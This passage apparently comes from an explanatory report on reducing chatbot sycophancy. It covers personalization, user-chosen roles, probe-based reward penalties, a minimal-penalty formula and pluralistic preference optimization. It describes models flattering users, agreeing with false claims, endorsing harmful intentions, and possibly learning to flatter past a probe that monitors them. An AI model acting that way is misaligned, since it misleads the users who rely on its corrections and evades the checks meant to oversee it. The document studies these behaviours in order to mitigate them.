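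Letting users' ratings adjust how confident a chatbot sounds is particularly risky. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, and it also made factual errors harder to notice. Adapting to ratings might therefore make the chatbot's mistakes more persuasive without changing its claims.

The same rule could apply to stored profiles. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models with a one-paragraph description of the user placed directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Describing someone other than the user made little difference. The researchers suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. The software could still use the profile afterwards to choose the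 answer's length and format.

Some users want to change how much the chatbot challenges them. Anderson and colleagues propose letting them choose a role in advance: a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly justify its objections, and the user could overrule it. This is better than inferring the role from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user who chose a coach while calm may still dislike its challenges and rate them down. But the people who most need a challenge may never choose the coach, and Anderson and colleagues don't test the proposal.

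### Penalising agreement in the reward

A developer who retrains on ratings can leave the buttons alone and subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy inside the reward model itself. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on about 400 labelled examples, and it then sorted new examples correctly 94% of the time. The corrected reward is

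corrected reward = R − λ · S

The corrected reward is R − λS, where R is the original reward, S is the probe's sycophancy score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has R = 2.0 and S = 3, while an honest one has R = 1.6 and S = −2. The flattering answer has the higher original reward, but with λ = 0.1, the corrected rewards are 1.7 for the flattering answer and 1.8 for the honest one.

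Papadatos and Freedman tested this on feedback about 300 poems. A chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the software picked the one with the highest reward. They measured how much more positive the chosen comments were when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As the software had more comments to choose from, this gap widened with the original reward, which came from a model called UltraRM, but narrowed with the corrected reward.

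Another reward model, Starling-RM, hardly favoured sycophancy. Choosing comments by its original reward reduced sycophancy, and training a chatbot on that reward made the chatbot only slightly more sycophantic. This may be because Starling-RM learned from comparisons made by a language model rather than by people, although that language model was also prone to sycophancy. Developers should therefore measure whether a reward favours agreement before trying to correct it.

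These experiments only selected among finished answers. A chatbot trained against the probe for many rounds might learn to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect. Feedback on poems is also mostly a matter of judgment, so the results don't show that the penalty makes factual answers more accurate.

### How large the penalty should be

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that, on roughly 30–40% of questions, public reward models gave a higher average reward to answers that endorsed the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. The researchers generated 64 answers of each kind for every question.

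They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making this worse. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The penalty for agreeing with a false claim is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, the penalty is zero.

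Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, agreeing answers have a reward of 1, correcting answers have a reward of 0, and β is 1. Training then raises agreement to

0.2 · e / (0.2 · e + 0.8) ≈ 40%

The formula gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. This prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. The researchers prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it.

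The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The developer therefore needs a reliable way to recognise both false claims and agreement with them. This is hardest when the agreement is implied, for example when an answer leaves out the objection. OpenAI presumably faced the same difficulty with its sycophancy reward for GPT‑5.

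### Personal advice without a right answer

A check for false claims doesn't help much with a question like "Was I unfair to my sister?" For such questions, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, bring in the other people affected. In one of their examples, a researcher asks whether it is all right to let an AI write conference reviews. The training works as follows:

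1. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in the matter, such as the authors of the reviewed papers, and keeps the most relevant.
2. The model writes several answers, some of them from those people's perspectives.
3. The frozen copy plays each of these people, and the user, and decides whether each would accept or veto an answer's endorsement or criticism of the user.
4. Training makes answers that everyone accepts more likely than answers that someone vetoes.

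No real users give ratings in this process. The results below are percentages, except the last row, which is in percentage points. The ideal value in every row is 0.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4 | 3.4 |
| Sides with a user whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0 | 34.1 |
| Sides with both people when each describes the same conflict | 62.9 | 26.6 |
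| Difference from how often humans endorse the user, general advice | 17.8 | 8.0 |

A model that criticised everybody would get perfect scores in the first three rows. The last row is better evidence that the model didn't just become harsher, because endorsing users too rarely would also worsen its result there. Still, the trained model sided with a third of the users whom readers had judged in the wrong.

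Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate version on each kind of question, so the results don't show how well a single chatbot would handle all of them. The same model simulates everyone involved, and may leave out an objection that the real sister would raise. They also didn't combine the method with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the therapy experiment described earlier, a veto model caught most harmful answers, but repeated training on ratings still produced a chatbot that gave some.

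The method is also poorly suited to the amoxicillin question, because the person most affected is the user herself, and a simulated version of her might well accept the answer that praises her.
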